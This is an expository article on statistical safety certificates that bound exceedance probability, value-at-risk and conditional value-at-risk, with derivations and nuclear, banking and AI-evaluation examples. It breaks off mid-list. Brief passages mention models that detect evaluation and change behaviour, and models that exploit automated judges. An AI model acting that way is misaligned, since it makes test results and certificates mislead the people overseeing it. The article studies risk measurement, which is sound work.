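# Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and exceedance probability as certified quantities

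## What a statistical safety certificate states

A statistical safety certificate is an upper bound on some feature of a system's losses, together with a stated chance that the bound is wrong. A tester computes it from a finite number of test runs, without knowing how the system works inside. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, trace the idea to the tolerance regions of 1940s statistics, which contain a chosen fraction of a population with high probability, such as 90% of future cases with probability 99%. Nuclear engineers rely on such bounds in accident analysis, and machine-learning researchers have adopted them for predictors too complicated to inspect. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how they have been extended to language models, where they limit the error rate or a high quantile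 of the loss.

A certificate can bound several features of the losses. The exceedance probability is the chance that a loss passes a given threshold. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the quantile that all but a small share of losses stay at or below. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. The buffered probability of exceedance (bPOE) inverts CVaR and is the share of worst outcomes whose average loss equals the threshold. The same kind of guarantee is possible for all four, but a system can be judged safe enough by one and unsafe by another.

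### Losses and test runs

Let X be the loss from one use of the system, a number that is larger when the harm is worse. X is random because the conditions of use vary. People choose the scale. In an example about software that reads MRI scans, Bates and colleagues set the loss at 100 for the most severe mistake, a missed stroke, and at 0.1 for the least severe.

The distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x) is the probability that the loss X is at most x. If an outcome counts as a failure when its loss exceeds x, the failure rate is P(X > x) = 1 − F(x). For a probability near 1, such as 0.99, the corresponding quantile is the smallest loss level at which F is at least that probability.

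A certificate is needed because the tester does not know F, which would determine all four quantities, and has only the losses X₁, …, Xₙ from n runs. The conditions of each run are drawn independently from the conditions of real use, and the system stays the same throughout.

### The form of the guarantee

Write R for the true value of the quantity in question and U for the bound that the tester computes from the sample. Every certificate then has the form

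P( R ≤ U(X₁, …, Xₙ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The certificate states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test sample, the true quantity R is at most the reported bound U. R is fixed but unobserved, and the probability describes how U varies from one sample to the next. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees of this form for a family of quantities that includes the mean, VaR and CVaR.

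Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether it will rain and makes 38 errors on 100 test examples. An exact calculation gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.47 for the true error rate. The upper end alone is a certificate, with δ = 0.05, that the true error rate is at most 0.47. The gap between the observed error rate of 0.38 and this bound allows for the possibility that the 100 examples were unusually easy.

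Langford's theorem holds for every classifier and every distribution of examples. Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free because it is valid for any loss distribution, provided that the draws are independent and, for some quantities, that the loss has a known upper bound. A method can be only partly distribution-free. In *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026), the final VaR bound is distribution-free, but the surrogate model is not, because its construction depends on a particular distribution.

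### Threshold, tail mass and error probability

A certificate involves three numbers that are easily confused. The threshold x is a loss level, in the units of the loss. The tail mass β is the fraction of outcomes that make up the worst cases. The error probability δ is the allowed chance of drawing a sample that leads to a false certificate.

All three are explicit in an example from nuclear accident analysis. Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, works with simulations of an accident in which a large pipe breaks and the reactor core loses its coolant. The loss is the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel, which must stay below 2200 °F. US practice requires 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the temperature stays below this limit. A common way to meet this requirement is to run the simulation 59 times and report the highest temperature. Here x is 2200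 °F, and β and δ are both 0.05. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the same percentages to describe a fuel safety limit.

β and δ are easy to confuse because both are 5% here. If the certificate is true, at most a fraction β of accidents run hotter than the reported temperature. In about a fraction δ of analyses, or one in twenty, the reported temperature is too low and the certificate is false.

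Shockling demonstrated the one-in-twenty failure rate by treating a database of 2,725 simulation results as the entire population, with a true 95% quantile of 1771 °F. Across ten thousand repeated analyses of 59 runs each, the reported temperature averaged 1921 °F, but about 5% of the analyses reported a value below 1771 °F. With 181 runs per analysis, the appropriate bound is the fifth-highest result instead of the highest. The average then fell to 1839 °F, and about 5% of the analyses were still too low. The larger sample tightened the bound and made the errors smaller, but no less frequent, because their frequency is δ, which had not been changed.

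For the exceedance probability, the tester fixes x and the certificate bounds a probability. For VaR, the tester fixes β and the certificate bounds a loss level, which somebody then compares with the threshold, as the nuclear analysts do. The tester chooses δ in both cases, but a small δ does not make a system safe. A certificate that the failure rate is at most 0.01, with δ = 0.001, is compatible with a system that fails once in a hundred uses.

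The literature has no common notation, so a letter alone doesn't identify the quantity it stands for. Shockling uses β for the confidence level. *Fast Risk Certification* uses β for the certificate's failure probability and δ for the tail level. In *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for certifying AI systems under risk regulation, Levy and Perl (2026) use δ for the failure rate an authority is willing to accept. A reader who sees "δ = 0.05" in a safety document therefore has to check whether it means a share of uses or a share of tests.

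δ describes how often the procedure fails, but it can be mistaken for the probability that a particular certificate is false. Once the tests are over, U is a fixed number and the certificate is either true or false. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random and has a known success rate, from the interval it produces, which is fixed. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, assigning a probability to that particular interval requires a further assumption, a prior distribution over the possible true values.

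Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1,000 systems are submitted for approval and all of them exceed the permitted failure rate. With δ = 0.05, about 50 could pass by luck, and all of their certificates would be false even though the method had worked as promised. The share of certificates that are false depends on how many bad systems are submitted, so it cannot be determined from one system's test data.

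Many trained people misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. The survey probably overstates the confusion somewhat. One statement expressed "95% confidence" that the true mean lay inside the reported interval, which many careful people would accept as loose shorthand, and later researchers criticised the questionnaire's method. But other surveys with different questions also found widespread errors.

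### What the guarantee presupposes

The error probability accounts only for the chance that a random draw produces a misleading sample. It does not account for the possibility that the tester sampled the wrong conditions, measured the wrong thing or used the test results to help choose the system.

Langford says the theory's only unverifiable assumption is that the samples are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. Even the rain example fits this assumption imperfectly, since one day's weather resembles the next. Bates and colleagues require the test data to come from the same distribution as the later cases, although the training data may come from elsewhere. The certificate therefore applies only to the conditions sampled. Shockling notes that an analyst who wants a statement about accidents in January should use the temperatures possible in January.

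An AI agent's conditions of use include its own earlier actions, which makes them harder to reproduce. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse tests in which an agent attempts the separate steps of a dangerous task from prepared starting points. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At δ = 0.025, we can certify from these results that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 probability of completing the whole task over a campaign of 169 attempts, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results certify that bound for only 10 attempts.

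Both figures also require the success rates from the prepared starting points to be at least as high as those in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say explicitly that the audit does not test it. Matching the average rates would not be enough. If every attempt succeeds in the 1% of campaigns that have some hidden condition and fails in the rest, a tester who starts each attempt in a fresh campaign measures a success rate of 1% at each step. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of two successful steps in a row, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

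Sampling real use brings the test closer to deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates how often a language model will misbehave from a uniform sample of real traffic. Errors remained, partly because the traffic changed but more because the simulated environment did not match the real one. A harder problem is that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The losses in testing and in deployment then have different distributions, however carefully the tester samples the inputs. Most certificates also don't cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker picks inputs for the damage they do. Levy and Perl's method measures failures under random disturbances, not attacks.

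The loss must also be measured correctly. Shockling's temperatures come from a computer code, so strictly, the certificate covers only the code's predictions. When Shockling added random error with a standard deviation of 80 °F to those predictions, the 59-run analyses bounded the true quantile 96.9% of the time, up from 94.9%, so the error did no harm in this case. A constant bias, however, shifts every reported bound by its full amount. A code that ran 80 °F too cool would therefore produce false certificates far more than 5% of the time. Engineers deliberately bias such codes upward for this reason.

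If the losses are themselves estimates, the certificate has to account for the uncertainty of each one. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) puts an interval around every loss and adds the probability that at least one interval is wrong to the probability that the sample is misleading. This works for random error of known size, but it does not help when a scoring rule misses the harm altogether. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists examples of such failures from AI practice, including automated judges that a model has learned to exploit, and classes them as meta-failures because they hide all other failures.

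Finally, the certificate presupposes that the developer settled on the system before seeing the test results. Suppose a developer instead tries twenty versions, each on a fresh sample with δ = 0.05, and releases one that passes. If all twenty are actually over the limit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To compare m candidates, Snell and colleagues compute each bound with δ/m instead of δ. For twenty versions, that means using 0.0025 for each, which keeps the chance of any false bound to 5% or less but makes the bounds looser. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a tester who decides on the number of runs or the criterion for passing after looking at the results also needs a separate calibration for the combined procedure.

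A certificate also expires when the system changes. Under the definition in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a certificate consists of a bound, the assumptions behind it and a scope, and it does not carry over to an upgraded model or a different mix of tasks.

### Two systems for comparison

Even when every assumption holds, the choice of quantity remains. Two artificial systems make the differences easy to follow.

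- System A loses 10 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0.
- System B loses 10,000 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0.

The comparison between A and B comes out differently depending on whether one uses the exceedance probability, VaR, CVaR or bPOE.

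## Exceedance probability and value-at-risk

The exceedance probability is the probability of a loss above a given level, and value-at-risk reverses this by giving the loss level for a chosen probability. Both come from the distribution function F, so a tester who has bounded one has also bounded the other.

### Definitions, with and without jumps

For a threshold x, the exceedance probability is

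P(X > x) = 1 − F(x).

Insurers often quote the reciprocal of the exceedance probability, which *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) calls the return period. A yearly loss with an exceedance probability of 0.01 has a return period of 100 years.

The inequality is strict, so a loss equal to x does not count as a failure. This matters only if the loss equals x with positive probability. System A loses 10 with probability 0.005, so P(X > 10) is 0 but P(X ≥ 10) is 0.005. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, use the strict inequality and point out that some engineers do not. A safety requirement should therefore state whether an outcome exactly at the limit is a failure.

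Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, define value-at-risk at a level α between 0 and 1 as

VaR_α(X) = min{ z : F(z) ≥ α }.

If F is continuous and strictly increasing, VaR at level α is the single loss level at which F equals α. If F has jumps, there may be no such level. Suppose the loss is the number shown by a fair die. F is 0.5 at 3 and about 0.667 at 4, so it never equals 0.6. VaR at α = 0.6 is 4, the lowest loss level at which F is at least 0.6. The probability of a loss above 4 is 1/3, which is less than the tail mass β = 0.4. A lemma in *An ordering for the strength of functional dependence* (2025) shows that, in general, the probability of exceeding VaR is at most β, and that it equals β when F is continuous at VaR.

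F can also be flat. It equals 2/3 from 4 up to, but not including, 5. The definition above uses the left end of this stretch, so VaR at 2/3 is 4. Some authors use the right end. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), which applies VaR to losses caused by AI, has a formula that gives 5. The two definitions differ only when F is flat at exactly α, but the result that follows needs the left end.

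### Why a bound on one is a bound on the other

For every threshold x and every level α between 0 and 1,

VaR_α(X) ≤ x exactly when P(X > x) ≤ 1 − α.

To prove this, write q for VaR_α(X) and note that the condition on the right is the same as F(x) ≥ α.

Suppose first that F(x) ≥ α. Then x is one of the levels z whose minimum defines q, so q ≤ x.

Now suppose q ≤ x. Since F never decreases, F(x) ≥ F(q). Since q is one of the levels in the definition, F(q) ≥ α. So F(x) ≥ α, which completes the proof.

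The proof depends on the minimum existing, which means that F has reached α at q. Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, call this the attainment property and derive it from the right-continuity of distribution functions. F is at least α at every level just above q, and F(q) is the limit of those values as the level falls towards q, so F(q) is at least α too. The proof doesn't require a smooth distribution, so it covers the die as well as systems A and B. It would fail with the right-end version of VaR. For the die, P(X > 4) is exactly 1/3, but that version of VaR at 2/3 is 5, which is greater than 4.

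Engineers and bank regulators both rely on this equivalence. Engineers often require a structure to stay within a limit with some high probability, and Sarykalin and colleagues show that this requirement is a limit on VaR. In banking, a position passes a VaR test when its VaR is at most 0. According to Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018), in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*, passing means only that the position loses money with probability at most 1 − α.

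A certified bound U on VaR_α also certifies that at most a fraction β of future losses exceed U. The two statements are true for the same samples, so the tester can make both with a total error probability of at most δ.

### What changes in use

Despite the equivalence, the two certificates are not interchangeable, because one gives a loss and the other a rate. *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices*, an actuarial monograph, considers an insurer that is willing to lose more than $100 million only once in 100 years. The insurer can find the loss with a 1% exceedance probability and compare it with $100 million, or find the exceedance probability of $100 million and compare it with 1%. If it knows the true distribution, it will reach the same conclusion either way. But if the insurer fails the test, the first calculation might show a loss of $140 million at the 1% level, which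 suggests how much reinsurance to buy. The second might show that losses above $100 million have a probability of 1.8%, which indicates how much rarer they would have to become.

The highest temperature in the 59-run nuclear analysis was 1921 °F, which is 279 °F below the 2200 °F limit. That margin is reassuring, but it does not lower the certified bound on the exceedance rate below 5%. The true rate could be 4% or one in a million.

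The two certificates also require different records. An exceedance certificate requires only a record of whether each run exceeded x. A tester who has kept only these yes-or-no results cannot compute a quantile from them, and must repeat the test if the regulator later changes the threshold. A certified quantile can be compared with any threshold, including one chosen after the test.

The equivalence also allows us to bound VaR without a direct sample of losses. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) starts from a prediction set, a set of possible states of the world that contains the true state with probability at least α. Let M be the worst loss a planned action could cause in any of those states. The loss can exceed M only if the true state is outside the set, so P(X > M) ≤ β and VaR_α ≤ M. Simeone, who works with utilities instead of losses, also proves that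 the best choice of set makes this bound exact. A badly chosen set is still valid, but it can include rare disastrous states that make M much larger than VaR.

### How a small change in probability can move VaR a long way

For both A and B, F is 0 for losses below 0 and 0.995 at 0. Since 0.995 is more than 0.99, VaR at 0.99 is 0 for both systems. The only loss above 1 is 10 for A and 10,000 for B, and each occurs with probability 0.005, so P(X > 1) is 0.005 for both.

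Now let the probability p of B's large loss vary. The exceedance probability P(X > 1) is p. VaR at 0.99 is 0 when p is at most 0.01 and 10,000 when p is larger. If p rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the exceedance probability rises by 0.0001 and VaR rises by 10,000.

The jump occurs because B has no losses between 0 and 10,000, so F stays at 1 − p across that gap. When 1 − p drops below α, the smallest loss at which F reaches α moves from 0 to 10,000. A change in α can cause the same jump. When p is 0.005, VaR is 0 for every α up to 0.995 and 10,000 above it. For this reason, Sarykalin and colleagues warn that VaR can increase dramatically with a small increase in α, and suggest calculating it at several values of α.

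A quantile certificate therefore gives little indication of how close a system like B is to the limit. Two testers whose samples differ by a single failure could report quantiles of 0 and 10,000, but they would report only slightly different exceedance rates.

The exceedance probability also jumps, but it does so when the threshold moves. For system A, P(X > x) is 0.005 at x = 9.99 and 0 at x = 10. A threshold is therefore a poor choice if many losses fall exactly on it or very near it.

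### How often, but not how badly

A and B have the same P(X > 1) and the same VaR at 0.99, even though B's failures are a thousand times worse. This insensitivity to severity is the main objection to both quantities. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) lists it as one of the two most important criticisms of VaR; the other is that the VaR of a sum can exceed the sum of the VaRs. Bignozzi and colleagues observe that a bank could accumulate losses of any size beyond the chosen quantile without changing its VaR. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace VaR at 0.99 with CVaR at 0.975 as the standard measure of market risk. *A tale of two risk measures* (Wang, 2021) attributes the decision to the committee's desire for a more prudent treatment of the tail.

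Rockafellar and Royset give an engineering example in which the difference is less extreme. A structure must bear a load of 100, and the designer can choose between two designs, each with an average strength of 150. The first design's strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. The second's follows a triangular distribution and never falls below 98.4. Both designs fail with probability 0.000429, so a designer who computes only the failure probability has no reason to prefer either. However, the second never falls short by more than 1.6, while the first falls short by more than 2 with probability 0.000263, so more than half of the first design's failures are worse than any failure of the second.

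Ignoring the size of rare losses does more damage when somebody optimises for exceedance probability or VaR, because the easiest way to improve the figure may be to make those losses larger. In a case study by Sarykalin and colleagues, the portfolio with the lowest VaR had a maximum loss about 20% higher than that of the portfolio with the lowest CVaR.

Optimisation is also harder. The failure probability estimated from a sample is the fraction of runs that fail. As the design changes, this fraction stays constant until a run crosses the threshold, then jumps, so an algorithm that relies on gradual improvement has no direction to follow. Neither failure probability nor VaR is generally convex in the design, so an algorithm can also stop at a local optimum. Mausser and Romanko (2014), in *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based Value-at-Risk*, describe minimising VaR over a set of scenarios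 as a difficult integer programming problem. These difficulties do not arise when certifying a finished system.

Ignoring the size of extreme losses also has the advantage of making estimates more stable, because such losses are rare and hard to measure. Bellini and Liebrich add that quantiles exist even for losses so heavy-tailed that their mean and CVaR are infinite.

### Several thresholds and the whole curve

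Defenders of the exceedance probability can reply that a threshold of 1 was the wrong choice for comparing A with B. If only losses above 100 matter, the threshold should be 100. Raising α similarly moves VaR further into the tail.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X > 1) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| P(X > 100) | 0 | 0.005 |
| VaR at 0.999 | 10 | 10,000 |

The reply is convincing when everything beyond the threshold is about equally unacceptable. When severity continues to matter, one threshold is not enough, and Bignozzi and colleagues propose a maximum exceedance probability for every loss level, with lower limits for larger losses. If the limits change only at levels u₁ < … < uₙ, a system needs to pass only n tests, VaR at level αₖ being at most uₖ for each k. The worst margin is

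max over k of ( VaR at level αₖ − uₖ ).

Suppose that at most 1% of uses may cause any loss and at most 0.1% may cause a loss above 100. For A, the two differences are 0 − 0 = 0 and 10 − 100 = −90. The larger is 0, so A passes. For B, the differences are 0 and 10,000 − 100 = 9,900, so B fails. In a financial setting, 9,900 is the extra capital that would make B acceptable.

With enough thresholds, the tester traces out the whole exceedance curve, the graph of P(X > x) against x. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, construct it from a list of accident scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. They sort the scenarios by damage, add up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards, and smooth the resulting staircase. They reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a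 frequent minor accident. They argue that no single number is enough: "It takes a whole curve." The curve determines F, so it contains all the information about severity that any single point on it leaves out.

A tester can also certify the whole curve. Snell and colleagues start from a function G, computed from the sample, that lies at or below F at every loss level with probability at least 1 − δ. Then 1 − G(x) is an upper bound on the exceedance probability at every threshold x, and the quantiles of G are upper bounds on VaR at every level. All these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the tester may choose the threshold after seeing the data, but the bound at any particular threshold is usually looser than one designed for that threshold alone.

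Exceedance curves do not always show which of two systems is safer. Suppose system C loses 10 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. C has the higher exceedance probability at thresholds below 10, and B has the higher from 10 up to 10,000. To rank them, somebody must decide how many small losses are as bad as one large loss.

A sample also cannot exclude rare losses larger than any it contains, so above the largest sampled loss, a distribution-free G has to stay below 1 until it reaches a known loss ceiling. If the tester certifies only a few thresholds, the exceedance probabilities at those thresholds still do not depend on the size of the losses above the highest one. With 100 as the highest threshold, B has the same exceedance probabilities as a system that loses ten million with probability 0.005.

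## Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst share β of outcomes. Every loss in the tail contributes to it, so it rises when rare losses become larger, even if they don't become more frequent. At level 0.99 it is 5 for system A and 5,000 for system B.

### An average of quantiles

For a loss X with level α and tail mass β = 1 − α,

CVaR_α(X) = (1/β) ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from α to 1.

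The integral adds up the quantiles at all levels above α, and dividing by β, the length of that range, gives their average. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) derives this formula for expected shortfall and shows that expected shortfall equals CVaR. Engineers often call CVaR the superquantile.

For system A, VaR is 0 at levels from 0.99 to 0.995 and 10 at levels above 0.995. Each range covers half of the tail, so CVaR at 0.99 is the average, 5. The same calculation for system B gives 5,000. B's CVaR is a thousand times A's because its failures are a thousand times as large, even though both systems have a VaR of 0 at 0.99.

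CVaR at level α is the average of the loss quantiles at levels above α. None of these quantiles is below VaR at α, so CVaR is never less than VaR. The two are equal only if losses above VaR have probability zero.

### Why it is not simply the expected loss beyond VaR

CVaR is often described as the expected loss given that the loss exceeds VaR. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) defined it as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR, but they assumed that F was continuous. Under that assumption, losses above VaR have probability exactly β, and the two definitions are equivalent.

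If F has a jump at VaR, the losses above VaR can have probability less than β while the losses at or above VaR have probability more than β, so neither group is exactly the worst share β. Systems A and B both have such a jump at 0.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss, given a loss of at least VaR | 0.05 | 50 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Expected loss, given a loss above VaR | 10 | 10,000 |

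Only the failures have losses above VaR, and they make up half of the worst 1%. Every use of the system has a loss of at least 0, so the condition in the second row excludes nothing and gives the ordinary mean.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, deal with the jump by splitting it. They take all the outcomes above VaR, then add just enough of the probability at VaR to bring the total to β. For A, that means the failures, with probability 0.005, and another 0.005 from the 0.995 probability of no loss. In general,

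CVaR = λ · VaR + (1 − λ) · E[X | X > VaR], where λ = (F(VaR) − α)/β.

For the fair die at α = 0.6, VaR is 4 and its weight λ is 1/6. The expected score above 4 is 5.5, so CVaR is (1/6) × 4 + (5/6) × 5.5 = 5.25. In a sample, splitting the jump in the distribution at VaR can mean averaging a fractional number of runs. For example, the worst 5% of 59 nuclear simulations is 2.95 runs, which consists of the two hottest runs and 95% of the third.

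The difference matters most when failures are very rare. Let B's large loss have probability p again. The expected loss above VaR is 10,000 for any p above 0 and up to 0.01, even one in a billion. For larger p it is undefined, because VaR is then 10,000 and no loss exceeds it. The expected loss at or above VaR is 10,000p for p up to 0.01, where it reaches 100, and 10,000 for any larger p.

CVaR rises steadily from 0 at p = 0 to 10,000 at p = 0.01, and stays at 10,000 for larger p. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR is also continuous in α for any distribution with a finite mean, so a slightly stricter level cannot make it jump, as it can with VaR.

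The terminology is inconsistent. Some authors use "mean shortfall" for the expected loss above VaR and "tail VaR" for the expected loss at or above it, while others use both as synonyms for CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" because, when the loss distribution has jumps, CVaR may not equal the expected loss conditional on any event defined by the loss. Anyone relying on a CVaR certificate for a system with such a distribution should therefore check which formula it uses.

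### The minimisation formula

CVaR can also be calculated without finding the quantiles first. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is

CVaR_α(X) = min over γ of { γ + E[(X − γ)⁺]/β }.

Here (X − γ)⁺ is the excess of the loss over γ, which is X − γ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an operator sets aside a reserve γ for each use, and every unit of loss beyond the reserve costs 1/β, or 100 when β is 0.01. The expression in braces is the expected total cost of the reserve and the excess losses. A larger reserve ties up more money but reduces the expected cost of excess losses. VaR is the reserve that minimizes the expected total cost, and CVaR is that minimum cost.

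To see why, increase γ by a small amount h. The reserve costs h more. Each loss above γ now exceeds the reserve by h less, which reduces the expected cost of the excess by about h · P(X > γ)/β. The total cost therefore changes at the rate

1 − P(X > γ)/β.

The rate is negative while P(X > γ) is greater than β, so increasing the reserve γ lowers the objective. Once P(X > γ) is at most β, the rate is zero or positive, and increasing γ further does not lower the objective. The smallest γ at which this happens is VaR. If F equals α over a range of losses, every γ in that range minimizes the objective, and VaR is the left end of the range.

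We still have to show that the minimum cost equals the average of the quantiles. We write q for VaR at α. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, the quantile at level U has the same distribution as X. Quantiles exceed q only at levels above α, so E[(X − q)⁺] is the integral of VaR_u − q over u from α to 1. Dividing by β gives CVaR − q, and adding the reserve q gives CVaR.

For system A at 0.99, the objective is 5 − 99γ when γ is negative, 5 + γ/2 when γ is between 0 and 10, and γ beyond that. The minimum is 5, at γ = 0. A tester who guessed γ = 2 would get 6, which is too high but still a valid upper bound. Every γ gives a valid upper bound, so an upper bound on the expected excess over any fixed loss level gives one on CVaR, even if the tester doesn't know the quantile.

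Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the formula for choosing investment portfolios, where it removes much of the difficulty of optimising VaR. An algorithm can adjust the portfolio and γ together, and the average excess in a sample changes gradually with the portfolio, whereas a failure count jumps. If the loss is a convex function of the decision and the set of allowed decisions is convex, the whole problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. For a portfolio, whose loss is linear in the amounts invested, the sample version is a linear program.

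### From a CVaR bound to a failure rate

Suppose that CVaR at level α is at most c. Since VaR is no greater than CVaR, it is also at most c, and the equivalence between VaR and the exceedance probability gives

P(X > c) ≤ β.

A's CVaR of 5 therefore guarantees that losses above 5 have a probability of at most 0.01. The true probability is 0.005.

The guarantee becomes stronger for thresholds above c, provided that losses are never negative. For any t > c,

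P(X ≥ t) ≤ βc/t.

To prove this, let r be P(X ≥ t). Since t is above c, r is at most β, so the worst share β includes every outcome with a loss of t or more. These outcomes contribute at least rt to the total loss in that tail, and the other outcomes in the tail contribute at least 0. The total is β times CVaR, which is at most βc. So rt ≤ βc, and dividing by t gives the result. This argument applies Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large value in terms of the mean, to the tail alone.

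With β = 0.01 and c = 5, the probability of a loss of 1,000 or more is at most 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A certificate that VaR is at most 5 would only bound this probability by 0.01. The CVaR bound cannot be improved without more information, because a system that loses t with probability βc/t and otherwise loses nothing meets the bound exactly. For System A, where t = 10, the bound is 0.01 × 5/10 = 0.005, which equals its actual failure rate.

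The bound requires non-negative losses. Consider a system that loses 100 with probability 0.005 and otherwise gains 90 (a loss of −90). Half of its worst 1% consists of gains, so its CVaR is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 90 = 5. The formula would then put the probability of losing 100 or more at no more than 0.0005, a tenth of the true value. If losses can be negative but never fall below a known value a, measuring them from a instead of 0 gives the valid bound β(c − a)/(t − a).

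For thresholds below c, a CVaR bound alone gives no useful limit on the failure rate. A system that loses 5 in every use has the same CVaR as A, but it exceeds a threshold of 1 every time, whereas A exceeds it in 0.5% of uses. A CVaR at or below the failure threshold is enough to show that the failure rate is at most β, but a system with a much higher CVaR can also have a failure rate that low.

### From a failure rate to a CVaR bound

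A bound on the failure rate limits CVaR only if there is also a limit on how bad failures can be. Suppose that P(X > t) is at most p, with p no greater than β, and that losses never exceed a ceiling b, which is at least t. Then

CVaR_α(X) ≤ t + (b − t)p/β.

Setting γ = t in the minimisation formula shows that CVaR is at most t + E[(X − t)⁺]/β. The excess (X − t)⁺ is never more than b − t, and it is 0 unless X is above t, which happens with probability at most p. Its expected value is therefore at most (b − t)p, so CVaR is at most t + (b − t)p/β.

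Suppose a tester has certified that losses exceed 1 in at most one use in a thousand, and no loss can exceed 1,000. With β = 0.01,

CVaR ≤ 1 + 999 × 0.001/0.01 = 100.9.

In the worst case, a tenth of the tail consists of losses of 1,000 and the rest of losses of 1, which averages exactly 100.9. The bound depends heavily on the ceiling b. If b were a million, the bound would be 100,000.9, and without a ceiling there would be no bound. To lower the bound to 2 with the original ceiling of 1,000, the tester would have to certify a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

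Converting one way and then back loses information. A tester who keeps only the figure 100.9 can conclude that losses above 100.9 have probability at most 0.01, but cannot recover the original guarantee about losses above 1. However, as with conversions between VaR and the exceedance probability, these conversions do not add to the error probability.

A tester who knows more about the losses than one exceedance probability can do better. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, bound the CVaR of X using a second variable Y, such as the output of a cheaper simulator. Suppose that, at every threshold, the exceedance probability of X is at most ε higher than that of Y, with ε less than β, and that neither can exceed b. Then the CVaR of X is at most

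(ε/β)b + (1 − ε/β) · (the average of Y over its worst share β − ε).

This reduces to the bound above when Y always equals t and ε = p. If the simulator's worst 0.9% of losses average 20, with ε = 0.001, β = 0.01 and b = 1,000, the bound is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 20 = 118. The 0.001 discrepancy contributes 100 of this, because the real system's losses could be at the ceiling wherever the simulator might be wrong.

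### The worst expected loss under changed probabilities

CVaR is also the highest expected loss that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if no probability may be multiplied by more than 1/β. Formally, it is the maximum of E[WX] over all weights W that lie between 0 and 1/β and average 1. Pariente and Indelman cite this interpretation as a reason to use CVaR in risk-averse decisions.

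The minimisation formula shows why no allowed weighting W can give more than CVaR. Since W averages 1, E[WX] equals γ + E[W(X − γ)] for any γ. Replacing X − γ by its positive part, and then W by its largest allowed value, 1/β, cannot decrease this expression. So E[WX] is at most γ + E[(X − γ)⁺]/β for every γ, and the smallest of these bounds is CVaR. A weighting reaches CVaR if it gives weight 1/β to every outcome above VaR, none to those below, and just enough at VaR itself to make the average 1. Acerbi and Tasche use the same weights, without the factor 1/β, to represent the tail.

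For system A with β = 0.01, the failure probability can rise by a factor of 100, from 0.005 to 0.5. The expected loss then rises from 0.05 to 5.

A CVaR certificate therefore has some value even when test conditions do not match real use. Suppose the system responds to each condition as it did in testing, and no condition is more than 100 times as likely in deployment as in the test. A certified CVaR of at most c at level 0.99 then guarantees that the mean loss in deployment is at most c. The guarantee does not cover conditions that have zero probability in the test distribution, because any positive probability in deployment would exceed the 100-fold limit.

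The guarantee also covers only the mean. Limiting CVaR in deployment requires a smaller tail mass in the test. For example, a certified bound on the average of the worst 0.1% of test outcomes also bounds the average of the worst 1% in deployment, if no condition becomes more than ten times as likely. Taking the worst 1% can multiply a probability by up to 100, and the change in conditions can multiply it by up to another 10, for a total of 1,000, which is the most that a tail mass of 0.001 allows.

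### Equal averages and infinite averages

Because CVaR is an average, very different tails can have the same value. Three systems with a CVaR of 5 at level 0.99 are:

- one that always loses 5;
- system A, which loses 10 with probability 0.005;
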